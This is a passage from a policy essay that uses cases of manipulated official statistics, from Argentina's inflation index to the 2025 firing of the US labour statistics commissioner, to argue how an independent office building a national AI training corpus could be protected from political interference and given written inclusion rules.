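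Cavallo found the same gap using prices from a second Argentine supermarket, and again using only goods under government price controls. He also matched 45 goods to the basic food basket that INDEC uses to measure extreme poverty. By March 2011 the online cost of this basket had risen by 91 percent and the official cost by 31 percent. When farmers blocked roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the online cost jumped while the official one barely changed. Using online prices, he estimated that 6.69 percent of the population was in extreme poverty, compared with the official figure of 2.5 percent.

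The official rate rose and fell with the online rate, at about a third of its level. Cavallo suspected that officials had altered the final figure rather than thousands of individual prices. Only a handful of people see that figure before publication. MercoPress (2024) reported that the charges against Moreno were broader and included violating secrets, destroying records and falsifying public documents on seven occasions. An outside index can show that an official figure is false, but witnesses and internal records are needed to show how officials falsified it.

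The government also targeted people who measured inflation independently. Moreno's department fined several consultancies, including one that Bevacqua had set up after leaving INDEC, for publishing higher rates. Appeal courts later annulled the fines, according to El Cronista's *Revés judicial para el gobierno*. In February 2011 several economists received letters threatening them with large fines and jail, and most of those threatened stopped publishing. Seven provinces announced that they would no longer publish their own price indexes. Cavallo could continue because his software collected prices remotely.

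Formal confirmation came much later from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which requires its members to supply accurate data. Its board took up Argentina's inflation and GDP figures in July 2011 (IMF, 2011). In February 2013, six years after the takeover of INDEC, the board censured Argentina for making insufficient progress in correcting the figures (IMF, 2013). This was the first time the fund had censured a member, according to Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*. The board lifted the censure in November 2016 and praised the improvements to the price index (IMF, 2016).

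In August 2024 a court convicted Moreno and Beatriz Paglieri, who had run the index under him, and acquitted two junior employees. La Voz's *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno por manipular datos* reports that the appeal court upheld the convictions the following year and blamed manoeuvres by top officials for the total loss of trust in official statistics. But the convictions are not final. Cappiello's *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the appeal court left the trial court to decide whether too much time had passed to punish anyone. The evidence that the index was false does not depend on that decision.

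### Source figures: Greece's deficit

Anyone can look up supermarket prices, but calculating a government's deficit requires its accounts. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, depends largely on what member countries report about their deficits.

In 2004, after a change of government in Athens, Eurostat found that Greece had understated its deficits for several years. Eurostat kept questioning Greek figures, but the problem recurred. In October 2009 another newly elected government told Eurostat that the year's deficit would be 12.5 percent of GDP, although its predecessor had forecast 3.7 percent. In a January 2010 report, the European Commission blamed poor accounting and a system that left the figures open to political pressure and the electoral cycle. Public hospitals' unpaid bills were among the disputed items.

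Both corrections came after voters had elected a government with no reason to protect the old figures. Relying on a change of government to reveal manipulation is slow. It is also not wholly reliable, because a new government can gain by exaggerating the problems it inherited.

Andreas Georgiou's opponents accused him of exaggerating in this way. Georgiou, a former IMF official, took charge of Greece's new independent statistical authority in August 2010 and put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent of GDP. Eurostat accepted his figures without reservations. Greek prosecutors nevertheless charged him in 2013 with inflating the deficit at great cost to the state, and the courts did not drop the case until 2019. In 2017 a court convicted him of a lesser offence, breach of duty, because he had sent the figures to Eurostat without a vote by the authority's board, and gave him a two-year suspended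 sentence. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial in the breach of duty case.

Greece has been proven to have manipulated its deficit figures to make them look smaller, and it later prosecuted Georgiou for accurate work. The head of a corpus office who restored the mine inspectors' reports might face similar accusations of bias, and there would be no body like Eurostat to confirm that the restored version was right.

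### Withheld results: India and Argentina

A government can also withhold accurate figures. In December 2018 India's National Statistical Commission, an advisory body, approved the results of a new employment survey, but the government did not release them. The commission's acting chair, P. C. Mohanan, and another member, J. V. Meenakshi, resigned in protest in late January 2019. Days later the newspaper Business Standard published leaked results, which put unemployment at 6.1 percent in 2017–18, the highest in 45 years.

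Officials said the report was not final. The government released it on 31 May, after a general election and one day after the new cabinet took office, with the rate unchanged at 6.1 percent. Officials also argued that changes in the survey's design made comparisons with earlier decades unsafe. This was a reasonable objection to the 45-year claim, but it did not justify withholding the survey.

Resignations and a leak exposed the delay in less than two months. In November 2019, the same newspaper obtained another unpublished survey, which suggested that consumer spending had fallen. This time the government scrapped the survey, citing data quality. Outsiders could not properly assess that explanation because they did not have the data.

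A 2026 dispute in Argentina was over how to measure inflation rather than over a particular figure. The statistics agency, INDEC, was due to publish its first price figures under a new methodology on 10 February. Its head, Marco Lavagna, resigned on 2 February, and the government postponed the change within hours, according to *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the economy minister, Luis Caputo, acknowledged that Lavagna had left over a disagreement about the delay.

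The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) calls the delay interference. It notes that the method had been ready for over a year and that the minister wanted to wait for "disinflation". According to the Buenos Aires Times (2026), the opposition alleged that Lavagna had himself put off the new index until after the 2025 midterm elections, although Argentina's deal with the IMF called for it that December.

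None of this is evidence that INDEC published a false price in 2026, but a minister who decides when a new method takes effect can keep the old one for as long as it suits the government. The public learned of this delay within hours, largely because INDEC had announced the date months earlier.

### Pressure on a ranking: the World Bank

Until 2021 the World Bank published Doing Business, an annual ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. China was on course to fall to 85th place in the 2018 edition. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and aides to its president pressed the staff to look at China's score again, according to an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale that the Bank published in September 2021. At the time, the Bank was seeking support from its members, including China, for a capital increase. Staff considered changing the method,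 for example by including data from Hong Kong, before they altered several of the answers about China's laws. China ranked 78th, the same as the year before.

The inquiry also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. The Bank ended the ranking the day it released the findings. The evidence that data were altered is strong, but Georgieva's role remains in dispute. She was by then head of the IMF and denied wrongdoing, and the IMF's board concluded that the inquiry had not conclusively shown that she had acted improperly.

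Bank staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the 2018 edition came out. Outsiders had long criticised the ranking, but they could not calculate China's true place because it depended on which rules the Bank counted and how it scored them. The investigators had to rely on internal documents and interviews to work out what had happened. A training corpus is more like this ranking than like a price index.

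### Silent edits: US health data

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump directed US agencies to use the term "sex" instead of "gender". *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), a letter in the medical journal The Lancet, examined changes to federal health datasets over the next two months. Freilich and Kesselheim compared the agencies' current descriptions of their datasets with copies in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, mainly using the comparison function in Microsoft Word.

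According to results quoted in Mather's *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), 114 of 232 datasets (49 percent) had changed substantially. In 106 of these, someone had replaced "gender" with "sex". The agencies had logged or otherwise indicated the changes in only 15 of the 114 datasets, so the other 99 were changed without notice. In 89 datasets the edits affected how the data were classified, for example in column headings, and in the other 25 they affected descriptions.

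One of the datasets covered veterans' use of health care in 2021. The Department of Veterans Affairs published it in 2022 and did not change it until 5 March 2025, when it renamed the "gender" column. The dataset's change log was still empty on 1 May. If the original survey had asked people about their gender, the new heading would misdescribe their answers, even though none of the numbers in the column had changed.

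Freilich and Kesselheim looked only at words, so their study cannot show whether anyone changed the numbers. They could check only datasets with archived copies, which may not be typical. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the edit made the description more consistent, because the agency had used both words for the same data (The Journalist's Resource, *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*, 2025).

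The study proves that agencies made undisclosed edits, which is a narrower finding than its title suggests. The presidential directive was public, and people could argue with it as policy, but they could not tell which datasets it had affected. Freilich and Kesselheim published their results in July, about four months after most of the edits, and could do so only because an independent organisation had kept the old versions.

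The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) removed 203 databases between 21 January and 11 February 2025, by Freilich's count. *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government* (Freilich, Price and Kesselheim, 2025), an article on these removals, also describes laws from 1996 and 2003 that blocked data sharing and federal funding for research on gun violence. Public health officials believed the laws were meant to scare agencies away from collecting evidence of harm, and an archive cannot preserve data that were never collected.

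### Dismissal over unwelcome figures

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. The bureau routinely revises its first estimates as more employers reply to its survey. This revision was unusually large, although the bureau had announced larger ones before.

Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the numbers "rigged". According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, the Senate had confirmed her with 86 votes, including that of JD Vance, now the vice president, for a four-year term that began in January 2024. The term gave her little protection. The administration has never produced evidence that she or her staff manipulated anything.

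Trump then nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate approved Brett Matsumoto, who had joined the BLS as an economist in 2015, as commissioner (Mutikani, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, 2026). The 51 to 47 vote also covered dozens of other nominees. Matsumoto told senators that any change to data or methods would need approval from career staff and that the bureau would announce it in advance.

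Hours before the vote, the bureau had again made large downward revisions to its job figures for May and June, the largest since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. It had also reported job losses in several months since she left. A bureau under political control would probably have avoided publishing such unwelcome news. In this case, the official responsible for the figures was punished after an unsupported accusation, but there is no sign in the later figures that her dismissal changed the results.

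It may still have weakened the bureau. The administration had already disbanded outside boards that advised the statistical agencies on their methods, and the BLS lost many experienced staff in the layoffs and resignations of 2025. By one estimate, more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. A shortage of money had also led the bureau to collect fewer consumer prices and stop publishing about 350 producer price indexes. Some of this neglect began under earlier governments of both parties, and it can make figures less accurate even if no one orders them changed.

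### The price of distrust

In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, first released in April 2026, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues tried to work out what McEntarfer's dismissal cost the economy. They estimate that trust in the bureau's figures is worth about $25 for every $1 of its budget.

They used an event study, which compares a measure just before and just after a sudden event. Their measure was the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index, which tracks the share of US newspaper articles that use terms related to uncertainty about economic policy. The index rose by 126.8 points, from an average of 251.2 in the week before the firing to 378.0 in the week that began with it.

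The revisions and the resignation of Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, were also in the news on 1 August and could have contributed to the rise. To allow for the revisions, the team looked at how the index had moved after earlier jobs reports and subtracted 8.4 points, leaving 118.4. They then searched Google News for articles from that week that mentioned "uncertainty". Of the 253 they found, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the BLS, so they attributed the same share of the remaining rise, 18.6 percent or 22.0 points, to the firing.

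Earlier research by Bloom and two other economists had linked a 90-point rise lasting a month to a fall of 1.1 percent in industrial production. Bloom and colleagues scaled this down to 22.0 points and a single week, then applied it to the whole US economy:

loss = (22.0 / 90) × 0.011 × (12 / 52) × $31,098 billion ≈ $19.3 billion

The bureau's budget was $704 million, so the loss was about 27 times as large, which they report as "about $25".

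The most doubtful step is deciding how much of the loss to attribute to the firing. When the team instead compared the number of articles about McEntarfer with the number about Kugler, the firing's share rose to 70.4 percent and the loss rose fourfold to $73 billion, or more than $100 per dollar of budget. Articles that mentioned both the BLS and uncertainty might also have been counted wrongly, because they could have been about the weak job market rather than the firing.

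Another problem is that the index counts news coverage, so it can rise because journalists like a story even if no company changes its plans. Applying an effect on industrial production to all of GDP assumes that hospitals and restaurants react like factories. Nobody observed a $19 billion fall in output. The comparison with the budget can also mislead, since another dollar for the BLS would not buy $25 worth of trust. It may also be relevant that Groshen ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017.

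Some assumptions make the estimate too low. It counts only one week of extra uncertainty, although doubts about the bureau's independence probably lasted longer. The paper makes a reasonable case that distrust can cost far more than running a statistical agency, but the $25 figure is little more than an illustration. Whatever its size, the loss came from an accusation and a dismissal, and no figure is known to have been false.

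### What would expose a slanted corpus

Cavallo's index worked because anyone with an internet connection could estimate Argentina's true inflation rate without the government's help. A training corpus has no correct mix of documents to estimate, so if a university built a rival corpus and showed that the official one contained more ministry press releases, the corpus office could reply that the rival contained too few.

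Most of the other ways to detect manipulation require someone who knows what officials changed, or a copy of the data from before the change, rather than the true value. This table pairs each point of interference with its counterpart in a training corpus.

| Point of interference | Case in official data | What exposed it, and when | Counterpart in a corpus | Would the same means work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
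| Source | Greece's deficit figures | A new government with access to the accounts; months to years | Ministries withdraw or rewrite documents before handing them over | Yes, if the originals survive and the new government wants them back |
| Category | Relabelled US health datasets | Archived copies; about four months | Officials relabel protesters as rioters | Yes, if outsiders can download and keep every version |
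| Filter | Databases removed by the CDC | Researchers and journalists who tracked removals; weeks | A rule against "harmful" text excludes criticism of the government | Only for text that was public before its removal |
| Weight | The World Bank's ranking | Staff complaints; over two and a half years | The office counts press releases five times and inspectors' reports once | Staff could report it, but no outsider could calculate the right weights |
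| Timing | India's jobs survey | Resignations and a leak; under two months | The office holds back a critical inquiry report until after an election | Only if people know the report exists and when to expect it |
| Staff | INDEC in 2007; the BLS in 2025 | News reports; hours to weeks | A minister replaces the head of the office or its editors | Yes for a well-known head, less so for contractors who label and filter text |

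Staff are the most widely useful source of evidence in these cases, because they can recognize manipulation without knowing the true value, as long as they know what they would have done without the pressure. India's statisticians could resign over one number that newspapers understood, but a corpus editor who resigned over a change to a filter would have a harder time explaining to the public why it mattered. In South Korea, where company teams assemble much of the data, the people who know most may also depend on the government for their next contract.

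Testing models provides another kind of evidence, one that official statistics lack. Through their comparisons, Waight and colleagues found a slant in commercial models whose training data they could not see. A similar test might show that models trained on a national corpus were unusually favorable to the mining ministry, but it could not easily show whether a minister had arranged this or the ministry simply writes more than its critics do.

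The mine inspectors would be better witnesses because they know that they wrote 30,000 reports. If the corpus office published a list of its contents, the inspectors could see that the reports were missing. Outsiders might notice too if the reports had once been public, but otherwise only the ministry's own employees would know.

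## Giving the office that builds the corpus legal independence

If mine inspectors find their reports missing from a national corpus, they need someone with the authority to put them back. If the corpus office is part of a ministry, its manager may agree with the inspectors but still have to obey the minister. Statistical agencies have long had the same weakness, and governments have agreed on several sets of rules to correct it.

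The ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the UN General Assembly adopted in January 2014, have no legal force. The second calls on statistical agencies to choose their methods according to "strictly professional considerations", but none covers who hires an agency's head or sets its budget. The November 2017 edition of the European Statistics Code of Practice goes further by making professional independence its first principle and listing indicators that reviewers can check. The most detailed text is the US Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), a rule that binds 16 statistical agencies and the departments above them. Statisticians call it the Trust Regulation, and it took effect on 10 December 2024.

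### Where the office sits

The cheapest choice is a unit inside a ministry, which is how Taiwan and Britain run their programmes. Such a unit can start work quickly, and the minister answers to parliament for it. But the minister can also give its staff instructions that nobody outside the ministry sees. If the mining minister wanted the inspectors' reports removed from the corpus, a phone call to the minister in charge of it might be enough.

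A statistical agency may already have legal protection, and its staff are used to writing definitions, documenting sources and guarding personal records. They have less experience with prose, and deciding whether a ministry's history of a strike belongs in a corpus is closer to a librarian's work than to a statistician's. A small American agency could also put its legal status at risk by taking on a very large corpus, because the Trust Regulation covers only bodies whose activities are "predominantly" statistical.

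A legislature could instead create a new body by statute, outside any minister's chain of command, and specify in the same law what ministries must hand over and on what grounds they may refuse. This takes time and money, and the new body would begin with few allies. The mining ministry, for example, may take a long time to answer an office of thirty people that requests embarrassing documents.

Any of these could have a separate regulator. In Britain, the Office for Statistics Regulation checks official statistics against a code of practice, objects publicly when politicians misuse figures, and can suspend or cancel a statistic's accreditation. Its *State of the UK Statistical System 2026* reports that suspensions and cancellations have increased over the past two years, so accreditation is more than a formality. The separation is incomplete, because the regulator belongs to the UK Statistics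 Authority, whose board also oversees the main producer of statistics, the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Staff of a corpus office could complain to an outside regulator, but it could only publicise a problem unless the law let it order a correction.

For a country with a large text programme, a statutory body with an outside regulator looks safest. A ministry unit might be enough for rainfall tables and street photographs, because ministers have less reason to interfere with them.

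### Who appoints and dismisses the head

The European Code requires that heads of national statistical institutes be appointed through a transparent procedure based on "professional criteria only". The law must also specify the grounds for ending their appointment, which may not include "reasons compromising professional or scientific independence". A minister could therefore dismiss a head for fraud but not for publishing an unwelcome figure.

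The Trust Regulation makes the head of each agency responsible for nearly everything it protects, including methods, releases and access to data, but places no limit on who may appoint or remove that person. This is a serious gap, because whoever controls the head can control everything that person is responsible for. Even a fixed term did not protect Erika McEntarfer from being removed as head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

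The law could have an independent panel shortlist candidates to head the corpus office and the legislature confirm the choice, for a term longer than the government's. It could allow dismissal only on listed grounds, with written reasons and a vote in the legislature. Such strong tenure would also protect a poor manager. In June 2025 an independent review of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), led by Robert Devereux, concluded that the way the ONS was led had to change. The grounds for dismissal should therefore include serious failure in the job, judged by someone other than the minister.

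The legislature would also have to choose between a head who decides alone and a board that votes. The European Code gives the head sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases. A board is more attractive for a corpus, because there is no right answer for a single expert to find, and a minister would have to win over several people. But the law must make clear which decisions need a vote, so that nobody ends up in court for acting without one, as Andreas Georgiou did in Greece. The board could approve general rules for what the corpus contains and leave the head to apply them to particular documents.

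### Who sets the budget

A minister who cannot dismiss the head may still be able to cut the office's budget. The Trust Regulation requires each department to present its statistical agency's budget request separately, with its own figures and justification, so that a cut cannot be hidden in the department's total. The department must also give the agency's head the chance to join talks on that request with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget.

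If the department agrees that the funding request is too small for the agency to do its job, it must explain the consequences in writing. If the department disagrees, it has no such duty, but the agency can send its own account to OMB and the US chief statistician, who works there.

These rules make some cuts visible without preventing them. Congress voted $315 million for the National Center for Education Statistics for the 2025 fiscal year. According to *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), the education department and OMB had agreed to spend only $154 million of it by spring 2026. There were signs of further spending in May. The shortfall was easy to find because the agency has a separate budget line.

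A legislature could fund a corpus office for several years at a time and forbid the government to withhold the money. A longer grant makes it harder to discipline an office that wastes it, so three or four years may be a sensible limit. The office would also need control over its computers. The Trust Regulation lets an agency obtain services and software elsewhere if its department cannot supply what it needs, and a corpus office that depended on a ministry's servers would want the same right.

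### Who decides the contents

Under the Trust Regulation, each agency decides which statistics it publishes, what they contain and when they come out. Its department must let it publish without requiring "clearance of the content" by anyone outside the agency. The agency must publish impartially and completely, "without limitation or selection to promote a particular policy position or group interest". This duty also restrains the agency's own statisticians, who might have political preferences.

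The department must also give the agency control of its own website, including the ability to change pages without relying on a departmental official. This keeps the department's press office from burying or rewording a release. Such control would matter even more for a corpus office, because developers would download the corpus from the site. Whoever ran the site could quickly remove a set of documents, even if someone else had the legal right to select them.

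The regulation also separates statistics from policymaking and law enforcement by giving the agency exclusive authority over who may see its confidential data and use the systems that hold it. An official who regulates a company cannot look up the company's survey answers, even if the official works in the same department as the agency. The regulation does not require the agency to have its own building or minister.

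A corpus law could adapt three of these rules as follows.

| Rule for US statistical agencies | Redraft for a corpus office |
|---|---|
| A department must let its agency publish without outside clearance of the content. | No minister or public body may require its approval before the office adds, removes, labels or weights a document. A body that wants a document removed must apply in writing, on a ground listed in this law, and the office decides. |
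| An agency must publish completely, without selecting results to promote a policy position or a group's interest. | The office selects and weights documents only under published rules. It may not make, change or apply a rule in order to favour a government, party or group, or to shield one from criticism. |
| An agency alone decides who has access to its confidential data and the systems that hold them. | Only people whom the head has authorised may change the corpus, its labels or its weights. Nobody who makes policy, enforces the law or handles publicity for another public body may hold that authorisation. |

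The redrafted clearance rule reaches beyond the parent agency because the ministries with the most to hide will usually supply documents to the corpus rather than run it. The Trust Regulation sets a precedent, since it already places a department's duties on other bodies that work directly with a statistical agency. The redraft also covers withdrawals, which the mining ministry used to remove its inspectors' reports. If the ministry had never handed the reports over, the redraft would not help, and the law would need a separate duty to supply documents.

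The ban on selection needs the most rewriting, because building a corpus requires selection. Statisticians can publish all the main results of a survey, so a missing result looks suspicious, but a corpus office leaves out most existing text. Under the redraft, investigators would therefore examine whether the office followed its published rules and why it made them. Motives are hard to prove, so they would need internal messages or witnesses, as investigators did at the World Bank.

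A statistical agency has to control who can read its data, because people gave their answers in confidence. A corpus office would want developers to read nearly everything it holds. The danger is that the wrong people could change the corpus, so its access rule would need to limit who can edit it.

### How independence fails while the rules stand

The Trust Regulation gave US departments until 10 December 2026 to revise any policy, practice or structure that impedes their statistical agencies. Inspectors cannot begin reviewing compliance before that date. As of early December, the regulation appears to be still in force. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) described its requirements as current on 31 August, and there is no sign of a repeal since. But the Department of Commerce, the parent agency of the Census Bureau and the Bureau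 of Economic Analysis, has spent much of 2026 moving away from compliance.

On 4 June the department restricted how the two bureaus may protect privacy in published figures. If a village has three widowed men in their thirties, a statistician can add a small random number and publish a figure such as five (noise infusion), publish "fewer than ten" (coarsening), or leave the cell blank (suppression). The order permits only coarsening and suppression. The Census Bureau had used noise infusion in recent years, including after the 2020 census, according to its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

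The department's stated aim was accuracy. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users (APDU) accepts that aim as legitimate but argues that the order does not guarantee accuracy. Rounding can distort a table more than noise does, and the order could leave small places with hardly any figures. Kansas alone has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. APDU is a critic with an interest in detailed data, but by August the order had already led the bureau to indefinitely delay new one-year figures from the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey.

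Pierson and colleagues point out that the order also seems to conflict with the Trust Regulation, because the regulation lets each agency determine whether its ways of protecting confidential data comply with the law. The regulation's text supports their reading, and it also requires departments to let their agencies determine the methods they use to produce and publish statistics.

A parent agency could use the same tactic on a corpus. The mine inspectors' reports probably name injured miners, and a corpus office could mask the names and keep the text. If the parent agency allowed the office to protect privacy only by withholding whole documents, all 30,000 reports might be left out of the corpus, even though the order did not mention mines.

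Interference can also add material. On 18 August the Census Bureau issued an unsigned report about voting by noncitizens. NPR reported that it came from a team with ties to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Robert Santos, who ran the bureau under President Biden, said that its career experts had not been involved. A ban on outside clearance does not prevent this kind of interference, because nobody is blocking a publication. Control of the website does not prevent it either if the head of the agency is willing to publish. The remaining safeguard is the duty to be impartial, which somebody has to enforce.

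The next day Commerce revised its policy on scientific integrity. The new version, the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), omits the January 2025 version's commitment that nobody would suppress, delay or alter scientific findings for political purposes. In *The Sentence That Used to Protect American Statistics*, Wolfers (2026) counted ten mentions of "inappropriate influence" in the old text and none in the new, and concluded that the administration had made political suppression of data legal.

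The new policy leaves other federal regulations unchanged, so the Trust Regulation's rules on clearance and selection still apply to both bureaus. The policy also still prohibits falsification, including omitting results in a way that misrepresents the research. But employees can no longer cite a plain ban to a superior. If their bureau has no complaints procedure of its own, their complaints now go to an official whom the commerce secretary appoints. That official picks the five members of any investigating committee and makes the final decision. Complaints about people who work directly for the secretary go to the department's inspector general instead.

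A government can also leave posts empty. Pierson and colleagues found that only six of the 13 main US statistical agencies had permanent heads on 1 July 2026, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since gained one. The Census Bureau had been without a confirmed director since early 2025, the president had nominated nobody, and 18 of its 43 division and office heads were temporary. The Bureau of Justice Statistics has had an acting director since August 2023, so not all of this is recent policy. A temporary head may have full formal powers but also has a reason to please whoever will choose the permanent one.

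Britain had a longer leadership gap, without any sign of political hostility. Ian Diamond stepped down as National Statistician, the head of the whole statistical system, in May 2025. Emma Rourke filled in until December and then left, and on 25 June 2026 the post was still empty, with no interim holder. The UK Statistics Authority had also been under an interim chair since September 2025. The ONS had its own chief executive by then, and the Office for Statistics Regulation credits ONS managers with a recovery. But the regulator addressed most of its recommendations to the National Statistician "once appointed", so some of that work could not start. A corpus law could prevent such a gap by naming a deputy who takes over with full powers and letting an independent panel fill the post if the government misses a deadline.

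Staff losses do less visible damage. Pierson and colleagues found staffing figures for 11 US agencies, all of which shrank between 2024 and mid-2026, by 14 to 88 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics went from 2,321 employees to 1,846, the National Agricultural Statistics Service from 800 to 484, and the education statistics centre from about 100 to 12. These losses came largely from government-wide cuts, so they are not evidence of an attack on statistics in particular. Most of the agencies still publish regularly, and seven have begun hiring again.

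The cuts still weaken independence because they leave fewer people who could recognise interference. In *The Public Trust Rule Turns One*, Nancy Potok, a former US chief statistician, stresses that the regulation holds the smallest statistical agency to the same standards as the Census Bureau. An agency of 12 people will struggle to meet them. The Congressional Research Service had already noted in *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) that the agencies' budgets and capacity varied. In June 2026 the president also made about 8,000 federal employees easier to dismiss, including some statisticians at OMB, which coordinates the statistical system.

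Potok (2026), in *The Effectiveness of the US Approach to Statistical Agency Professional Autonomy*, concludes that laws and regulations can help considerably but need committed leaders to carry them out. The events of 2026 support this, but they also show the value of detailed rules, because Pierson and colleagues could name the clauses that the June order appears to breach. If a corpus office had only a mission statement, critics of a minister's order to it would have nothing so precise to cite.

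### Whether independence would give curators too much power

Voters can remove a government but not the head of an independent corpus office, whose choices might affect what millions of people hear from AI models about strikes, religion or the police. Statisticians can defend their independence on the grounds that it protects measurements, such as the inflation rate, that should not be settled by election. Curators cannot use this defence, because if half the country thinks school textbooks are unfair to strikers, a curator's professional training does not make the textbooks right. On this view, legal independence would move power over model values from politicians to people nobody elected.

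Official statistics also involve value judgments. The June order concerns one of them, how much accuracy a country should give up for privacy. This question is partly political, so elected officials have some claim to answer it. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* argues for clear lines between policy decisions and technical ones, and warns that "a policy choice can hide inside technical work". By that standard, Commerce could have set a goal, such as more accurate figures for small towns, and asked the bureaus to find the best method, rather than ruling out methods itself.

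The best reply to the objection is to divide the decisions in the same way. Elected politicians should decide what the corpus is for and settle the largest questions about its contents, such as how much minority-language text it needs, while the office decides which documents qualify. Ministers could still give the office general directions, provided they published them before the directions took effect. Five data organisations made a similar request in PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). They asked Commerce to publish a plan and invite comments before changing any data if it would not withdraw its order.

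Under such a law, the mining minister could propose excluding every accident report less than ten years old, but would have to defend the proposal in parliament and could not have 30,000 reports removed quietly. Voters would lose little control, because they never had any over quiet removals.

This reply resolves only part of the difficulty. A rule written in general terms can still target specific material. For example, a ban on "unproven allegations against public bodies" sounds fair but might remove most of what the inspectors wrote. Curators will also make thousands of judgments that no legislature foresaw. Where one party controls the legislature, as in China, public directions would do little to restrain the government.

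The objection is strongest for post-training data, because curators there choose or write the answers a model should imitate. SK Telecom could not have used a professional standard to decide which Korean values its records should reflect. A corpus office could provide only text for pretraining. Or it could commission several sets of examples from groups that disagree and let developers choose among them. Either option would reduce the office's power over model values, which is safer than relying on its good judgment.

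### Whether a corpus would damage trust in statistics

Housing the corpus in a statistical agency could harm the agency's figures even if the curators did their work well. Any national corpus will anger somebody, and if a newspaper found that a model trained on it favored the government, it could blame the agency that also publishes the unemployment rate. Distrust can affect the figures because many surveys depend on people's willingness to answer. The response rate for the US agriculture department's survey of planting plans fell from 44 percent in March 2025 to 38 percent in March 2026. The chair of the department's statistics board attributed the fall to a growing "trust gap" between farmers and the agency, Pierson and colleagues report.

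People might also fear that their survey answers would end up in a model. US statistical agencies promise to use confidential answers only for statistical purposes, which the Trust Regulation defines as describing or analysing groups without identifying their members. Training a language model on individual answers would be hard to fit within that definition. But people who did not believe the promise could stop answering surveys, even if the agency kept it.

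No direct evidence shows how large this damage would be. The general public's trust may change slowly. The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* found that 51 percent of US adults tended to trust federal statistics in September 2026. The figure had been 55 percent in June 2025, before McEntarfer's dismissal, but the difference is not statistically significant. Still, an agency that only half the public trusts has little trust to lose, and a quarrel over a corpus could last for years.

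The best reply is to accept the objection and put the corpus outside the statistical agency. A separate office with its own name, staff and website can adopt the rules on clearance, selection and access without involving the statisticians, and if the public stops trusting that office, it could still trust the unemployment rate. A country too small to pay for a second office could keep the corpus inside its statistical agency, with a separate head, separate computer systems and a legal ban on using survey answers as training text. Those barriers would protect confidentiality better than they would protect the agency's reputation, because journalists would still describe the corpus and the unemployment rate as the work of the same people.

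## Writing the rules for what goes into the corpus

A separate office with a well-protected head would still have to decide whether the mine inspectors' reports belong in the corpus, and how much weight to give them relative to the ministry's press releases. It would do so through inclusion rules, which specify in writing which documents enter a corpus, which are removed and how heavily each kind counts. Statisticians write comparable rules for every survey, but they have a great advantage over a corpus office because their results can be shown to be wrong.

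### The missing true value

An unemployment rate estimates a quantity that exists. Most countries count people as unemployed if they have no work, are available for it and have recently looked for it. Once a country adopts that definition, some definite share of the workforce meets it, whether or not anybody has asked them. Statisticians can therefore define bias as a distance:

bias = average estimate over many repeated surveys − true value

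If the true rate is 6 percent and a survey method gives 5 percent on average, perhaps because interviewers rarely reach people without a fixed address, the bias is −1 percentage point. Nobody observes the true rate directly, but statisticians can use a census or benefit records to estimate it closely enough to find errors of that size.

The last term of that formula does not exist for the make-up of a corpus, so a critic and an official may agree on every number describing the corpus and still disagree about whether it is biased. This is the main weakness of the comparison with official statistics, and better administration cannot remove it.

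An office can, however, put a stated target where the true value would be. If the rules give documents of kind k a share tₖ, and those documents have a share wₖ in the finished corpus, the office can report

departure from target = wₖ − tₖ

Statisticians could measure this departure as strictly as they measure unemployment, but their methods could not determine what t should be. Somebody has to choose it, and the choice is political. At least the choice becomes visible, because a government that wanted 75 percent of the mine-safety text to come from its own ministry would have to put that figure in writing.

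Much of the statisticians' rulebook also applies where there is no true value to measure. Insee's *The European Statistics Code of Practice* (2020), a summary by France's statistical institute, lists the Code's 16 principles. "Accuracy and reliability" depends most directly on having a true value. Impartiality, relevance, coherence and clarity would all be meaningful for a corpus.

### Rules to write before collecting anything

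Survey designers begin by stating a target population, such as all households in the country. A corpus office could also begin with a precise rule: "Include every report that a public inspectorate has completed since 2000, mask the names of private individuals, and count each report once." Anyone can tell from such a rule what belongs in the corpus, but not from a mission to gather "good text about the country".

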